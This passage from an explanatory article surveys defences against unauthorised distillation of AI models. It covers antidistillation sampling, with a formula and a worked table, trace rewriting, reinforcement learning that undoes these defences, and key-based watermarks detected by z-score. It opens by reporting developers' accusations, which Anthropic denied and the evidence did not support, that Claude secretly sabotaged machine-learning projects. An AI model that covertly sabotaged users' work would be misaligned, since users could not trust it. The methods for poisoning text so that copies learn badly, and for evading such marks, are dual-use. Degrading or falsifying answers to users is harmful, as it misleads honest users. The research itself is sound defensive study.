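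That doubt returned in late November. Huxiu's *刚刚，A社否认“投毒AI研究* (2026), a Chinese report, says several developers, including the entrepreneur Pietro Schirano, accused Claude of secretly sabotaging their machine-learning projects. Anthropic replied that it had never trained Claude to sabotage work and that Claude sometimes makes mistakes. The evidence for sabotage was weak. When a researcher, Xinya Du, corrected one of the experiments, the gap shrank to a statistically insignificant 7%, and Claude had written about a quarter more code. Drew Breunig, the founder of a software company, said that a confession obtained by repeatedly questioning a model proves nothing.

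The accusations may well have arisen anyway, but the events of June must have made them easier to believe. A company that announces a policy of misleading suspected copiers would face the same suspicion after every bug and have trouble disproving it. If it kept the policy secret and somebody found out, the damage would probably be worse.

### Text that teaches a copy less

Some researchers have tried to alter an assistant's text so that people can still use it but a copy learns little from it. Savani and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, do this while the original is writing. They shift the probabilities for the next token towards tokens that would harm a copy trained on them:

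new probability of *y* ∝ exp( log *p*(*y*) / *τ* + *λ* · Δ(*y*) ).

Here *p*(*y*) is the original model's probability for token *y*. The temperature *τ* controls how random the choice is, and *λ* sets the strength of the defence. Δ(*y*) estimates how much harm the token would do.

To calculate Δ(*y*), the owner uses a proxy, a smaller model that stands in for the unknown copy. Let *g* be the direction in which changing the proxy's parameters would most increase its errors on some task, such as mathematics problems. Δ(*y*) is the rate at which the proxy's log-probability for *y* rises as its parameters move in that direction. The method therefore favours tokens that a slightly worse version of the proxy would be more likely to write. If a copy trains on such a token, its parameters tend to move the same way.

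Suppose the original is partway through a calculation and has three possible next words, with these made-up figures and *τ* = 1:

| Next word | Original's probability | *λ* · Δ | Probability with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "divide" | 60% | −0.5 | 39% |
| "so" | 30% | 0 | 32% |
| "perhaps" | 10% | +1 | 29% |

The best word is still the most likely one, but the weakest is now almost three times as likely as before. Over a few hundred words, the reasoning may drift. According to *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026), the original's output gets worse as *λ* rises, but the copy's accuracy falls faster. For the same loss of quality in the original, copies were considerably less accurate under the defence than when the original was simply made more random.

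The idea is close to Prediction Poisoning and has the same drawback, because every user gets the altered text. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) adds that checking only whether the original model still gets the right answer is not enough, because the defence also makes the product worse if the reasoning is no longer fluent and usable.

Copiers may also notice the damage and discard the affected text. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), one of the successors, deals with this by changing only a few influential parts of the reasoning, and treats the contest with a copier who looks for alterations as a game. It makes detectability part of its objective, which none of the successors mentioned earlier does.

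A third approach lets the original model finish its reasoning and then rewrites it. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), this cut a copy's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test of general knowledge, to about 10%, close to random guessing. The researchers added the words "Final Answer" after each model's reasoning to make it answer, so the low score doesn't come from copies that kept reasoning without answering. Swapping 30 tokens in each piece of reasoning had only a limited effect, while a more successful version changed over 100 on average in tests on school mathematics problems.

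A copy trained on spoiled text can still improve through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training rewards the attempts that succeed. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reached the conclusion in its title by applying this method to a small Qwen model trained on reasoning that antidistillation sampling had spoiled, at three strengths. The reward depends on the copy's own answers, so training can correct bad habits that the copy picked up from the spoiled text. Copiers already use reinforcement learning, if Anthropic's accusations are right. Anthropic says that they collected tens of thousands of tasks for it, and that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers for the same purpose.

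These alterations change the text of a reply whatever the prompt was, so they don't need unfamiliar or decoy inputs. But they depend on the copier seeing the reasoning. Anthropic and OpenAI now try to hide it, so the methods are most useful to companies that still show it in full.

### Marks that pass through ordinary replies

The owner of an assistant can also try to mark its replies and look for the mark in a suspected copy. The secret prompts that Nasery and colleagues attacked are of little use for this, because a copier will never happen to send them. Krishna and colleagues' scheme avoids this problem by giving planted false answers to 0.1% of live queries. At the scale of the campaigns that Anthropic described, the copiers would receive about 16,000 such answers. However, one in a thousand honest requests would also get a false answer, and a copy trained only briefly might memorise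 few of the planted answers, as Krishna and colleagues' question-answering copy did.

A gentler mark changes only the choice between words that would serve equally well. The owner uses a secret key to divide the possible next words into two halves, with a different division after each preceding word, and has the original slightly favour one half. No single reply is wrong. An independent model should choose from the favoured half about 50% of the time, and a copy that has picked up the habit will do so a little more often. With *n* word choices, the gap in standard deviations is

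*z* = (*s* − 0.5) · 2√*n*,

where *s* is the share from the favoured half. If a copy chooses from that half only 51% of the time, 40,000 word choices give a *z* of 4, which an independent model would reach about once in 30,000 tests. The owner has to count each pair of neighbouring words only once, because common phrases would otherwise distort the result.

Such a mark suits an assistant better than anything that depends on strange queries. The owner can check a copy by asking it ordinary questions, so the copy's operator has no odd prompts to filter out. The mark is also present in conversations that a copier buys from somebody else. A copier could weaken it by having another model reword the replies before training on them, but this adds a step and may reduce quality somewhat.

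A mark of this kind can prove that text from the original model entered another model's training, but not that there was a deliberate campaign to copy it. People publish assistants' replies on web pages, and other companies collect those pages. Developers also train on output from one another's models. Tom's Hardware cites a report that Thinking Machines, an American company, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its own model. If Kimi had learned a mark from Claude, a faint version of it might also appear in Thinking Machines' model, even though the company had never copied Claude.
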